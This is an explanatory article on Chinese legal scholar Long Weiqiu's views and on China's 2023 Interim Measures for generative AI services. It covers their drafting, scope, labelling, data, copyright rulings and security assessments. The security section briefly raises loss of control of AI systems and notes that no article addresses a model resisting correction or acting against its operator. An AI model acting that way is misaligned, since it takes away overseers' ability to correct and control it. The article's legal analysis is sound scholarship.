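# Long Weiqiu on regulating generative AI after ChatGPT

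## Who is Long Weiqiu, and what rules did China make after ChatGPT?

Long Weiqiu (龙卫球) is a Chinese legal scholar, a professor at Beihang University's law school in Beijing and for more than a decade its dean. Long specializes in civil and commercial law and space law, and has also written on data and artificial intelligence since at least 2017. In a 2019 paper, Long argued that AI legislation should pursue social as well as economic aims, whereas earlier technology law had aimed mainly at growth.

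Almost three years later, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Chinese government wrote rules for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), led the drafting of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 3 commits the state to give development and security equal weight. Long had posed a similar problem in 2019, though Long's concern was the economy and society, and "security" in Chinese law covers state security as well as public safety.

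### Career and public role

Beihang is an engineering university under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its law school does work related to technology policy. According to the law school's news items, Long was already dean in June 2012, when Long lectured ministry officials on administration according to law. In the same week, the national radio office chose the school to support preliminary research for a Radio Law, but this does not show that Long personally drafted anything.

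According to the law school, the Supreme People's Court awarded Long a major research project on compiling the Civil Code, and work began in January 2016. China adopted the code in 2020. RCSSTEAP's *Long Weiqiu*, a staff page of the regional space-education centre at Beihang, also lists Long under space law and policy.

Long next turned to data. *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* (Long, 2017) is a study of how to construct a new type of property right in data. It covers two civil law questions, who owns a thing that anyone can copy and what exactly the owner holds.

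Long was dean throughout the months in which the CAC wrote the Interim Measures, and left the post between May 2024 and March 2025. When Long spoke at Nanchang University on 6 May 2024, Long was still dean and also headed Beihang's institute for advanced study in the humanities and social sciences. By 17 March 2025 the law school was referring to Pan Weijiang as dean, in a notice about Pan's article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. Pan was also dean in November 2026, according to Cao (2026), *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？*, a report from a Beijing seminar on AI and the rule of law.

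None of this shows that Long helped draft the Measures. The order that issued them lists seven agency heads and no outside experts, but that alone proves little, since such an order would not list advisers.

### The 2019 paper

In *人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式* ("The 'technology–society + economy' paradigm of AI legislation"), Long (2019) begins by claiming that legislators have followed a "technology–economy" paradigm since modern times began. A paradigm here is roughly the aim legislators have in mind when they write law about science and technology. In Long's view, they considered technology only in economic terms and wrote law to bring it into use. Long grants that for two or three hundred years this stimulated both the use of technology and economic growth.

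Long then makes two objections. The first applies to technology in general, not only AI. Long argues that legislators who look only for growth neglect the social character of technology, and that laws designed without regard for social effects help cause increasingly serious technological and social risks.

The other objection is that AI makes the neglect more dangerous. Long argues that AI has a stronger social side than any earlier technology because of its enormous disruptive potential and its cognitive ability. To use an example that is not Long's, a steam engine replaced muscle, and the law could treat it as equipment with an owner. A program that ranks job applicants or writes a news item does work for which societies already hold people to standards of fairness and truth, so its use immediately raises demands for social rules. Long calls these demands complex and urgent, and singles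 out concern for human value, meaning the worth of human beings as such.

Long therefore proposes that AI law move to a "technology–society + economy" paradigm with a dual structure, one part economic and the other social. Legislators would still pursue growth but would stop treating it as the whole purpose of the law.

Long's historical premise is disputable. The United States began inspecting steamboat boilers in 1838, after a run of fatal explosions, and later laws on medicines and nuclear power put public safety well ahead of output. Long's description fits patent law and research funding much better than technology law as a whole. The case for a social aim in AI law still holds, but the break with the past seems smaller than Long suggests, because boiler inspection and drug regulation offer precedents to build on.

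A legislator who adopts the dual structure also needs some way to rank its two aims when a safeguard delays a useful product. Long attaches four principles to the structure, which may provide one, but the paper's abstract does not list them. The paper appeared in December 2019, before ChatGPT and the Interim Measures, so applying it to either means inferring from a general argument.

### From ChatGPT to the Interim Measures

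OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Chen (2023), in *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT"), reports that it reached a million users within five days and more than 100 million in under two months. Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies soon released their own chatbots. The CAC published draft rules on 11 April 2023. *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, described Chinese firms at the time as scrambling to offer products like ChatGPT.

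The public could comment on this April draft until 10 May. The CAC's leadership meeting adopted a text on 23 May, only thirteen days after the comment period closed. Six other bodies gave their consent:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
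- the Ministry of Public Security
- the National Radio and Television Administration

The joint order is dated 10 July 2023. The agencies published it on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

The CAC issued the April draft alone. It issued the final order jointly with the ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning, whose job is to promote technology, as well as the police and the broadcasting regulator. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in their commentary *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the final text was much revised after public feedback and is more tolerant of an immature technology.

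CNN described China as one of the first countries to regulate generative AI, according to Gong (2023) in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, an article in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The European Union had proposed its broader AI Act in 2021, but it entered into force only in August 2024.

### Legal rank and statutory basis

China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national statutes. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules within their own fields, and these rank below both. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, so they cannot override a statute, and the agencies can replace them without going to the legislature. The word "interim" (暂行) in the title marks them as provisional.

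The rank of the Interim Measures shows most clearly in their penalties. Under Article 21, the authorities punish violations according to the statutes that already apply. Where no statute or administrative regulation provides a penalty, they may issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the violation within a set time. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. The Measures set no fines, so any heavy financial penalty has to come from a statute, and any criminal liability has to come from the criminal law.

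Article 1 names four statutes as the basis:

- the Cybersecurity Law, which governs the operation of networks
- the Data Security Law, which governs the handling of data in general
- the Personal Information Protection Law, which governs data about identifiable people
- the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which exists to promote research and its use

The agencies added the last of these to the final text, according to Han Kun (2023), the English version of the firm's commentary. The other three are mainly laws of protection and control, written to contain harm. The addition also gave the Measures a basis in the promotional kind of science legislation that Long had criticised for its narrow aim. The combination resembles the pairing Long had asked for, but it does not show that Long influenced the text, because any of the economic ministries or the firms that sent in comments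 could have asked for rules that support industry as well as restrain it.

China has no general AI statute above the Measures. Haldanes (2024), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, found no comprehensive national law, only a variety of lower-tier rules that together had created two separate filing duties, one for certain algorithms and another for generative AI models. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for one technology or risk, then another for the next. Such rules can keep up with the technology, but a company has to work out its duties from several texts, and legislators have not settled by statute how to rank the rules' aims.

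### Whom the Measures cover

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. The rules therefore cover foreign companies that serve users in China from abroad. If such a company breaks them, Article 20 requires the CAC to notify the relevant bodies to take technical or other measures against the service.

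Most duties fall on the "provider". Article 22 defines this as an organisation or person that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. A firm that sells access to its model can therefore be a provider even if it never runs a chatbot itself. The article defines a user as an organisation or person that uses such a service to generate content. It does not define "the public", which will make some cases hard to decide. A university that opens a chatbot to its tens of thousands of students might call this internal use, while a regulator might count the students as members of the public.

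Under the third paragraph of Article 2, the Measures do not apply to industry associations, companies, educational and research institutions, public cultural bodies or professional bodies that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Duan and colleagues write that excluding development greatly reduces the compliance burden while a model is still being built, and that excluding internal use reassures the many companies that want to connect a generative AI service to their own work to make it more efficient. They write that both exclusions respond to public comments, and they read them as an example of inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎), the official formula for giving a new technology room to develop while watching its risks.

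The exclusion protects an organisation only while it offers nothing to the public. Once a developer launches a public service, it becomes a provider, and Articles 7 and 8 regulate how it trains its model and labels its data. Under Article 19, the authorities can also require the provider to explain the source, size and types of its training data and the rules for labelling it. A laboratory that hopes to launch a product therefore has good reason to follow the rules from the start. Purely internal users must still follow the statutes on data and personal information, which apply independently of the Measures.

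Article 2 also gives precedence to any separate state rules on using generative AI services in news publishing, film and television production, or literary and artistic creation.

### Long's statements since 2023

The one dated statement by Long from these years is a lecture on property in data, given on 6 May 2024 at Nanchang University, whose law school counts Long among its alumni. The host's account, *北京航空航天大学教授、知名校友龙卫球莅临南昌大学法学院开展“数据财产权化合理基础与结构原理”学术讲座* (Xiang, 2024), summarises Long's argument without reproducing the text.

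Long started from the "Data Twenty Articles", a central policy document of December 2022 that divides rights in data among different holders. Long distinguished company data, public data and personal data, and argued that the policy should be refined into a structure that treats the three differently but coordinates them. Long said property rights in data need to be classified and graded because the market uses data in such varied ways. Article 3 of the Interim Measures uses the same Chinese term, 分类分级, but applies it to regulators' supervision of AI services. The lecture is relevant to generative AI in one respect, since providers must train their models on data from lawful sources and property rules help determine which sources are lawful. Long does not make that connection in Xiang's summary.

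No article, interview or press quotation from 2023 or later in which Long discusses generative AI or the Interim Measures has been found. One may exist, most likely in *Legal Daily* or *People's Daily*, where Chinese law professors often comment on new rules. For now, Long's view of the Measures can only be inferred from the 2019 paper and the work on data.

Because Beihang's law school has changed deans, Pan's remarks could be mistaken for Long's. Cao reported that Pan, speaking as dean at the November 2026 seminar, called for AI legislation to balance security and development. Pan also argued that it was too early to treat AI as a legal person and that the law should for now treat it as an object, under product liability and risk grading.

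## Which risks does Long see in generative AI, and how do the rules meet them?

Long is not known to have commented on false information, personal information, intellectual property or security in generative AI. Other Chinese legal scholars have written about all four, and the Interim Measures address them. Long's work on data is relevant to what developers may use for training, and the 2019 paper gives a slight indication of which kind of security would concern Long most.

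### False information

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Training favours likely continuations, and no step in it checks a finished statement against the facts. The likely continuation is usually true when the text states a fact often and consistently, but when the text has few such statements, the model still tends to produce something in the right form. A user who asks for the publications of a little-known law professor may get a plausible title, a real journal and an invented year, because the training text contained thousands of references in that form.

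Engineers call such errors hallucinations. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes unverified generation as a potentially fatal flaw of language models. Developers have since reduced the problem by connecting models to search engines, but a model can still misreport a page it retrieves.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids generating "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息) that statutes or administrative regulations prohibit. The phrase covers information that is both false and harmful, so a wrong date in a history essay would normally fall outside it. For ordinary errors, the article requires only that providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. This is a duty to make an effort, and the article sets no maximum error rate. It presumably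 requires more of a service that gives medical advice than of one that writes stories, but it does not specify how much more.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. Li Aijun (2023), in a discussion of the new rules published by the news site Huanqiu, reads this as something like a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it acts properly once it learns of a problem. This reading seems generous to providers, because Article 14 lists their duties without granting immunity for meeting them. Article 9 also makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, whereas the usual safe harbour protects a company that only hosts what others have made.

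Neither article settles who pays when a user relies on a false answer. The Hangzhou Internet Court considered this in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university, then generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. The user sued the provider and lost. The court held that a chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the provider, and that the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It said providers must clearly warn users that output may be wrong and use the industry's usual technical safeguards, but need not guarantee that every answer is correct.

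Wu Zongxian and Xiao Yanqiu (2024) recommend something similar in *生成式人工智能的应用、风险与法律回应* ("Applications, risks and legal responses of generative AI"). They would give developers, operators and service companies a reasonable duty of care to limit false output. A fault rule is easier on an immature industry than strict liability, but users bear the loss from errors that occur despite the provider's care.

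### Labels for generated content

Article 12 requires providers to label generated images, video and other content under the rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for technologies that generate or alter media, including deepfakes. The CAC and three other agencies added detail in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025.

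The 2025 rules use two kinds of label. An explicit label is noticeable to people, such as a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on a picture. An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the information that describes the file. It records that the content is synthetic, which provider made it and a reference number.

*Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from Renmin University's law school, describes a profound change in how online content is produced. Platforms that distribute content also have duties, which matter because most people see generated images on social media rather than in the program that made them. Under the 2025 rules, a platform checks the metadata of what users upload. If it finds an implicit label, it must tell viewers that the content is generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares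 that AI made the content, it tells viewers that the content may be generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being generated.

If a user asks, a provider may still supply a file without an explicit label. It must first set out the user's labelling duties in the user agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months. The rules forbid anyone to remove or forge labels maliciously, but taking a screenshot drops the metadata even without malice, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave labels out. A label also shows only where content came from, not whether it is accurate, so labelling helps much more against faked footage than against a chatbot's mistakes.

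### Personal information

Developers of generative AI services collect personal information, often unintentionally, when they gather text and images for training, and users also type it into the services.

Article 7 requires a provider that trains on personal information to obtain the person's consent or meet another condition set by statute or administrative regulation. Consent is hard to obtain because developers collect much of their data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. A single page may name dozens of people who did not write it and whose contact details the developer does not have. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, consent must also be informed, and a person may withdraw it. A company can delete a name from a database, but training spreads a text's influence across a model's numerical settings, and engineers have no reliable way to remove one person's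 information from them without retraining the model.

Developers therefore look to the law's other conditions. European law allows companies to process personal data for their "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned, but the Chinese statute has no equivalent general ground. The most useful of its conditions covers information that people have published themselves or that others have lawfully made public. A company may process this information within a "reasonable scope" unless the person expressly refuses, and needs consent if the processing would seriously affect that person's rights. The main question Article 7 leaves open is whether training a commercial model falls within a reasonable scope. Someone who posted a telephone number to sell a bicycle, for example, did not expect a chatbot to repeat it years later.

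*论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径* ("On the legal risks and governance of generative AI"), an article in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, finds some provisions of the Interim Measures inadequate. It argues that the law should widen the scope of reasonable use for personal data and copyright works found in public data, because a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training data. This argument is strongest for information that is useful only in bulk, for teaching a model how people write, but weaker for private facts about identifiable people, which add little to a model's general ability and can harm those people.

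The division of data Long proposed in the 2024 lecture would be hard to apply to a crawled dataset, because a company's web page may contain both a customer's name and figures from a public register.

LexisNexis, the legal publisher, lists the penalties for breaching the Personal Information Protection Law as confiscation of unlawful gains, fines, suspension of business and loss of licences, with criminal liability in serious cases. In one example it gives, the authorities summoned the operators of ZAO, a Chinese face-swapping app, over the app's collection of facial data.

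Article 11 requires the provider to protect what users type in and the records of their use. The provider may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share records that identify a user. It must also handle people's requests to see, copy, correct or delete their information.

Article 11 repeats the word "unlawfully", so readers must consult the general statute to learn what counts as unlawful, and it does not specify whether a provider may train its next model on users' conversations. In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee asked providers to let users turn off such training within four clicks of the main screen. This opt-out protects people who know about it, but it does little for a patient whose doctor pastes a case history into a chatbot, because the patient has no account settings to change.

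### Intellectual property: training data

A developer copies works to train a model and may need permission to do so. Article 7 requires providers to use data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. It does not specify whether copying a work for training is an infringement, so the answer depends on the Copyright Law. Article 24 of that law, as amended in 2020, lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study and quotation, but does not include training a commercial model.

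There are obstacles besides copyright. According to LexisNexis, a company that scrapes so much content that its product can replace the source website is free-riding on that website's work. A property right in data, the subject of Long's 2017 study, might also give a claim to a company that compiled a dataset without writing any of the works in it.

The best-known Chinese ruling on a provider's liability concerned AI-generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. A Shanghai company with an exclusive licence to the character's image in China found that a website with a paid AI drawing function would produce pictures of him on request. The website's operator used another company's model through a programming interface. The licensee sued in the Guangzhou Internet Court, asking for 300,000 yuan and the removal of Ultraman material from the training data.

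In February 2024, the court found that some of the pictures were substantially similar to the original character, which infringed the right of reproduction. Others kept recognisable features and added new ones, such as long hair, which infringed the right of adaptation. The court then used the Interim Measures to decide whether the operator had taken reasonable care. It found the operator at fault because it had no complaints channel, which Article 15 requires, had not warned users against infringing others' rights, and had not labelled the pictures as Article 12 requires.

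The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about 1,400 US dollars, including costs. It also ordered the operator to prevent ordinary prompts from producing the character, for instance by filtering keywords. It refused to order the removal of training data, because the operator had not trained the model.

King & Wood Mallesons (2024), a Chinese law firm, describes the case in *人工智能的法律探究* ("A legal inquiry into AI") as the first of its kind. The ruling turned rules enforced by regulators into a standard of care that a private company could rely on in court. But part of the reasoning is weak. A complaints channel helps a rights holder stop copying, but labelling the picture as machine-made would not have made it any less close a copy of Ultraman. The ruling also did not address the training question, because the company that trained the model was not a defendant.

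A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou later that year, involved a platform that let users upload images and train small add-ons that adapt an existing image model to one character. Users had made and shared an Ultraman add-on. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had not itself infringed copyright but had helped its users to do so, because it should have known about such a famous character and had not taken the necessary measures. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and the intermediate court upheld the ruling in December 2024. A provider's liability thus came to depend on its role, and was stricter if its own service supplied the character than if its users did.

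The Hangzhou judges were also more lenient about training than about output. They reasoned that training a model on works could count as fair use if the purpose was not to reproduce the original expression and the use did not unreasonably harm the owner. This reasoning favours developers of general models, though the outcome of the case did not depend on how such a developer had gathered its data.

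### Intellectual property: rights in the output

The Interim Measures do not specify who owns what a model generates. Wu and Xiao would give the rights to the user. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result for a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image program Stable Diffusion. He had chosen and revised the prompts and settings over many attempts, and the court held that these choices made the picture an original work with him as its author. The court ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

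Later courts have asked for more evidence. In a case publicised in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's copyright claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the designer could not recreate the pictures or provide records showing original choices. Typing a request is therefore not enough to own the output, and anyone who hopes to claim copyright should keep their drafts.

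Chinese judgments do not bind other courts, unlike precedents in England or the United States. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines dedicated to AI disputes. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026), their 24 articles cover copyright and data training, restrict unauthorised face-swapping and voice synthesis, and forbid the unauthorised digital "resurrection" of dead people. The guidelines give judges nationwide a common starting point on matters that internet courts in three cities had largely worked out for themselves.

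### Security

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. In debates about AI, it can refer to state security, protecting networks and data from attack, or the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Long's 2019 abstract does not separate these meanings. Its emphasis on social effects and human value suggests that Long meant harm to people more than spying or hacking, but this is weak evidence for what Long would say about a chatbot.

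Other writers use the word differently. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, treats generative AI as a matter of national power, with the leading countries gaining productivity, influence over standards and control of information. The Beijing Institute of Technology article includes loss of control among its legal risks and traces it to "emergence", the appearance of abilities developers did not plan.

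The Interim Measures mostly concern state security and public order. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the country's image. The International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* puts upholding socialist core values first among the five principles it finds in the Measures. No article deals with a model that resists correction or acts against its operator's wishes.

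The main procedure, in Article 17, requires a provider whose service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The phrase comes from older internet rules, and 2018 regulations applied it to forums, blogs, chat groups, live-streaming and other services through which people can express opinions publicly or organise. Haldanes notes that the rules on recommendation algorithms already required such services to register.

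In practice, the regulator has expected public chatbots to go through the procedure. The phrase fits them awkwardly, since each user talks to a chatbot alone and cannot address a crowd through it, but a chatbot can give millions of people the same account of a political event. It is less clear whether the rule covers narrow tools, such as a public service that finds faults in engineering drawings. Article 17 has no list of covered services and no minimum number of users, so a cautious company will ask the regulator before it launches.

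The filing covers facts such as the algorithm's type and use, and includes the company's own assessment report, which deals mainly with data and output. Under the standards committee's 2024 document, a provider should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers should be acceptable. The provider should also prepare questions that the model should refuse and others that it should not, so that a model that refuses everything cannot pass.

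The committee then turned the document into a national standard. The ambiguous term 安全 appears twice in the draft's title. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, renders it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". CSET notes that the draft covers some cybersecurity concerns but is primarily about preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

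A test of this kind can show that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but it reveals little about whether an attacker could steal the model or how the model would behave as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The legislature has since gone beyond the Measures. China Daily reported in January 2026 that the revised Cybersecurity Law includes provisions on AI, including support for research and a call for closer monitoring of risks. These are general commitments, and Article 17 still does not specify what a provider must prove about an agent.

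## How does Long judge the balance between development and safety?

Long is not known to have assessed the Interim Measures, but Long's 2019 call for a social aim alongside the economic one offers a standard for judging them. Article 3 of the Measures also pairs two aims, development and security, which only partly match Long's. Development is close to Long's economic aim. Security covers matters that Long's abstract does not mention, such as protecting the state from subversion, and leaves out some of what Long calls human value. For example, a rule that stopped a chatbot from profiling a lonely user would protect that person's dignity but do little for security in the official sense.

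Long and the agencies may also differ over method. In the subtitle of the 2019 paper, Long writes of "leading" a new relationship between law and technology, and in the abstract Long gives AI legislation the task of taking all science and technology law into a new era. This suggests that Long wants the law to set a direction early. Inclusive and prudent regulation usually lets a product reach the market first and adjusts the rules afterwards. Long could therefore accept the aims of Article 3 and still find its method too passive, but no text by Long confirms this.

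### What Article 3 commits the state to

Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to give development and security equal weight and to combine the promotion of innovation with governance by law. It also promises effective measures to encourage generative AI, and supervision of generative AI services that is inclusive and prudent, classified and graded. The state thus encourages the technology as a whole but supervises only services, which fits Article 2's exclusion of research and internal use.

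Chinese officials used the phrase "inclusive and prudent" for ride-hailing and other platform businesses well before ChatGPT. A State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since January 2020, requires agencies to supervise new industries in this way. They may not simply ban a new business model or leave it unregulated. Nearly every real policy lies between those extremes, so the rule excludes very few.

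The case for this approach rests on a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can easily change how it develops but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境？* (2025) ("How to resolve the Collingridge dilemma in generative AI regulation?"), an article in a journal of Xihua University, argues that regulating by use or by specific risk leaves regulators behind the technology and poor at predicting its dangers. It proposes inclusive and prudent regulation based on clear duties, room for trial and error, participation, and review. The Interim Measures contain duties and inspections and let users report violations, but they don't set up a scheme for companies to test risky products under supervision.

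"Classified and graded" supervision is even less complete, because the Measures list no classes or grades. Article 16 leaves the relevant agencies to write such rules or guidelines for their own fields. The public-opinion test in Article 17 is the closest thing to a grade. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so a company can check whether its product is high-risk before building it.

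The phrase "equal weight" also gives officials no guidance when the aims conflict. Suppose a tutoring chatbot helps most pupils but occasionally gives one of them dangerous advice, and a fix would delay its launch by two months. An official could cite Article 3 to justify launching now or waiting. Any balance in the Measures therefore has to come from the specific duties, and comparing these with the April draft shows what the agencies were prepared to change.

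### What changed between April and July

Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, sets the two texts side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* ("Comparison of the Interim Measures with the draft"). Cai concludes that the duties in the final text are more restrained and that the state wanted to give providers a safe and relaxed environment in which to develop. Five changes matter most:

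| Subject | April draft | Final text | Whom the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Services offered to the public; research and internal use excluded | Developers |
| Truthfulness | Generated content must be true and accurate | Effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable | Developers |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to improve these qualities | Developers |
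| Retraining | Prevent a repeat within three months | Correct the problem, with no fixed period | Mostly developers |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious | None in the Measures themselves | Developers |

The change of scope does the public little harm while a model stays in a laboratory, but it does more when an organisation uses a model internally to make decisions about outsiders. For example, a company that uses a language model to summarise job applications is not offering a service to the public, so the Article 4 duty to prevent discrimination does not apply. A rejected applicant has to rely on labour law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

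The draft set a standard of truthfulness that no language model could meet. Every provider would have broken the rule on its first day, and officials would have had to choose whom to punish. The public lost less here than the wording suggests, but it did lose an advantage in court. A user who sued over a false answer could have cited the answer itself as a breach of the rules, whereas the Hangzhou Internet Court later required proof that the provider was at fault.

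The standard for training data had a similar defect. A model needs novels, advertisements and old newspapers to learn how people write, and much of that material is neither true nor objective. The draft also required that training data contain no content that infringed intellectual property. Under a literal reading of that rule, one pirated page among billions would have put a developer in breach. The final text instead forbids the developer to infringe others' rights, so it focuses on the developer's conduct rather than the contents of the dataset. Developers gained from both changes, but authors and publishers lost a rule that would have been easy to invoke.

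The three-month limit applied to rule-breaking content that the provider had found or users had reported. The provider had to filter it and also retrain the model, or take similar steps, to stop the model generating it again. Engineers can rarely promise that, because a user can phrase the same request in countless ways. Without the deadline, however, a user who reports a harmful answer has no date by which to expect a lasting fix. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, the Beijing Institute of Technology article, instead proposes a continuing system for assessing feedback on content, with ideas from "constitutional AI", a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Continuing assessment suits a product that changes every few weeks better than a single deadline does, but it would be harder for an outsider to check.

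PwC (2023), the accounting and consulting firm, reports in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* ("The Interim Measures formally take effect") that the agencies removed both the fines and the power to end a service permanently from the draft. PwC reads this as an attempt to balance technological development with regulation. The draft's maximum fine was 100,000 yuan, about 14,000 US dollars, which a large company would hardly have noticed. The agencies could not have gone higher, because in 2021 the State Council generally capped fines set by departmental rules at that amount. The Personal Information Protection Law, which still applies, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's turnover. The power to end a service was a more serious threat to companies than the fines, and under the final text the agencies can only suspend a service.

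Some smaller changes also loosened the rules. The draft required a security assessment before any public launch, but the final text requires it only for services that meet the public-opinion test. The agencies dropped the draft's ban on profiling users from what they typed. They also limited the duty to prevent over-reliance and addiction to minors, where the draft had covered all users. Li Aijun, the legal scholar who likened Article 14 to a safe harbour, also sees a lighter duty to be transparent about algorithms and approves of it as support for the industry.

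But the public gained in a few places. The agencies dropped a clause that would have required users to give their real identities, which helped protect users' privacy and also helped companies sign up users. They added health to the grounds on which a service must not discriminate. Cai's table also shows that the draft's first article named only the healthy development and proper use of generative AI as its purpose, while the final version adds national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. This change is the part of the revision closest to Long's paradigm because it makes social aims part of the rules' purpose. However, a purpose clause does not give an injured user a claim against anyone.

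Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"), calls the draft extremely control-heavy and the final text a sudden turn towards innovation. Comparing the two texts supports this account of the direction of change, but it does not prove that the final text favours industry too much, because the draft demanded the impossible and is therefore a poor measure of balance. However, the agencies added the promise to give development and safety equal weight in the same revision that loosened most of the duties.

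### Three objections to the claim of balance

Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China's recent AI rules, including the Interim Measures, offer the public little protection and mainly help the industry grow. On this view, a law can influence people by signalling government policy as well as by punishing violations. Article 3, for example, shows investors, and city officials deciding whether to subsidise a data centre, that the central government supports generative AI. Zhang expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals, but she warns that regulation may fall so far behind the technology that accidents, or even disasters, follow.

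Yin Ximing, who teaches innovation management at the Beijing Institute of Technology, sees the same flexibility as a strength. In Gong's article, Yin argues that administrative systems cannot keep pace with AI, and that a registration system leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University also describes the Measures as a more flexible response to unpredictable effects.

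Zhang and Yin both understate how strict the rules are for a public chatbot, since a company that must test its model and file the results before launch faces something close to a licensing requirement. Zhang's claim about weak protection is also less true now than when she made it. Two months before her claim, the Guangzhou court had used the Measures to hold a provider liable for copying Ultraman, and the labelling rules of 2025 gave viewers information they had lacked. But the company that won in Guangzhou had an exclusive licence. Ordinary users harmed by false answers or profiling have gained much less, and on that point the changes to the draft support Zhang.

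In *A Red Flag? China's Generative AI Dilemma*, a note in Harvard's law and technology journal, Abiri and Huang offer an explanation for this unevenness. They describe a precarious balance between the government's political need to pursue growth through technology and the Communist Party's commitment to controlling information and keeping politics stable. Generative AI threatens that control because it can quickly produce large amounts of realistic content.

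The revision fits their account. The agencies relaxed the duties on accuracy, data quality and profiling, but kept the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism and the security assessment for services that can influence opinion. Development and state security can therefore both benefit under Article 3 while users do not. This is the weakest point in the official claim of balance, and Long's standard would be most useful here because Long's social aim starts from the worth of human beings.

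The aims also conflict in particular provisions. Under Article 7, developers should make training data more objective and diverse, while under Article 4 they must uphold socialist core values and avoid forbidden political content. A developer can remove every text that might lead to a forbidden answer, which makes the data less diverse, or keep those texts and train the model not to repeat them. The Measures do not specify which to do. A cautious company will probably give up some diversity, because Article 4 concerns what a service generates and carries the greater political risk.

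### The dispute over a general AI law

A statute could settle some of this. In June 2023, between the April draft and the final Measures, the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it planned to send to the legislature. It listed the draft again in 2024, but in 2025 replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for such legislation in the official newspaper *Legal Daily*. According to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025), his call revived the debate over how China should regulate AI.

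On 11 May 2026 both the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published plans that included AI. *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development"), an interview by Chen Lei in *Legal Daily*, quotes both. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was more guarded, telling the bodies concerned to continue research and drafting and saying it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. A bill in that category has no date for a first reading.

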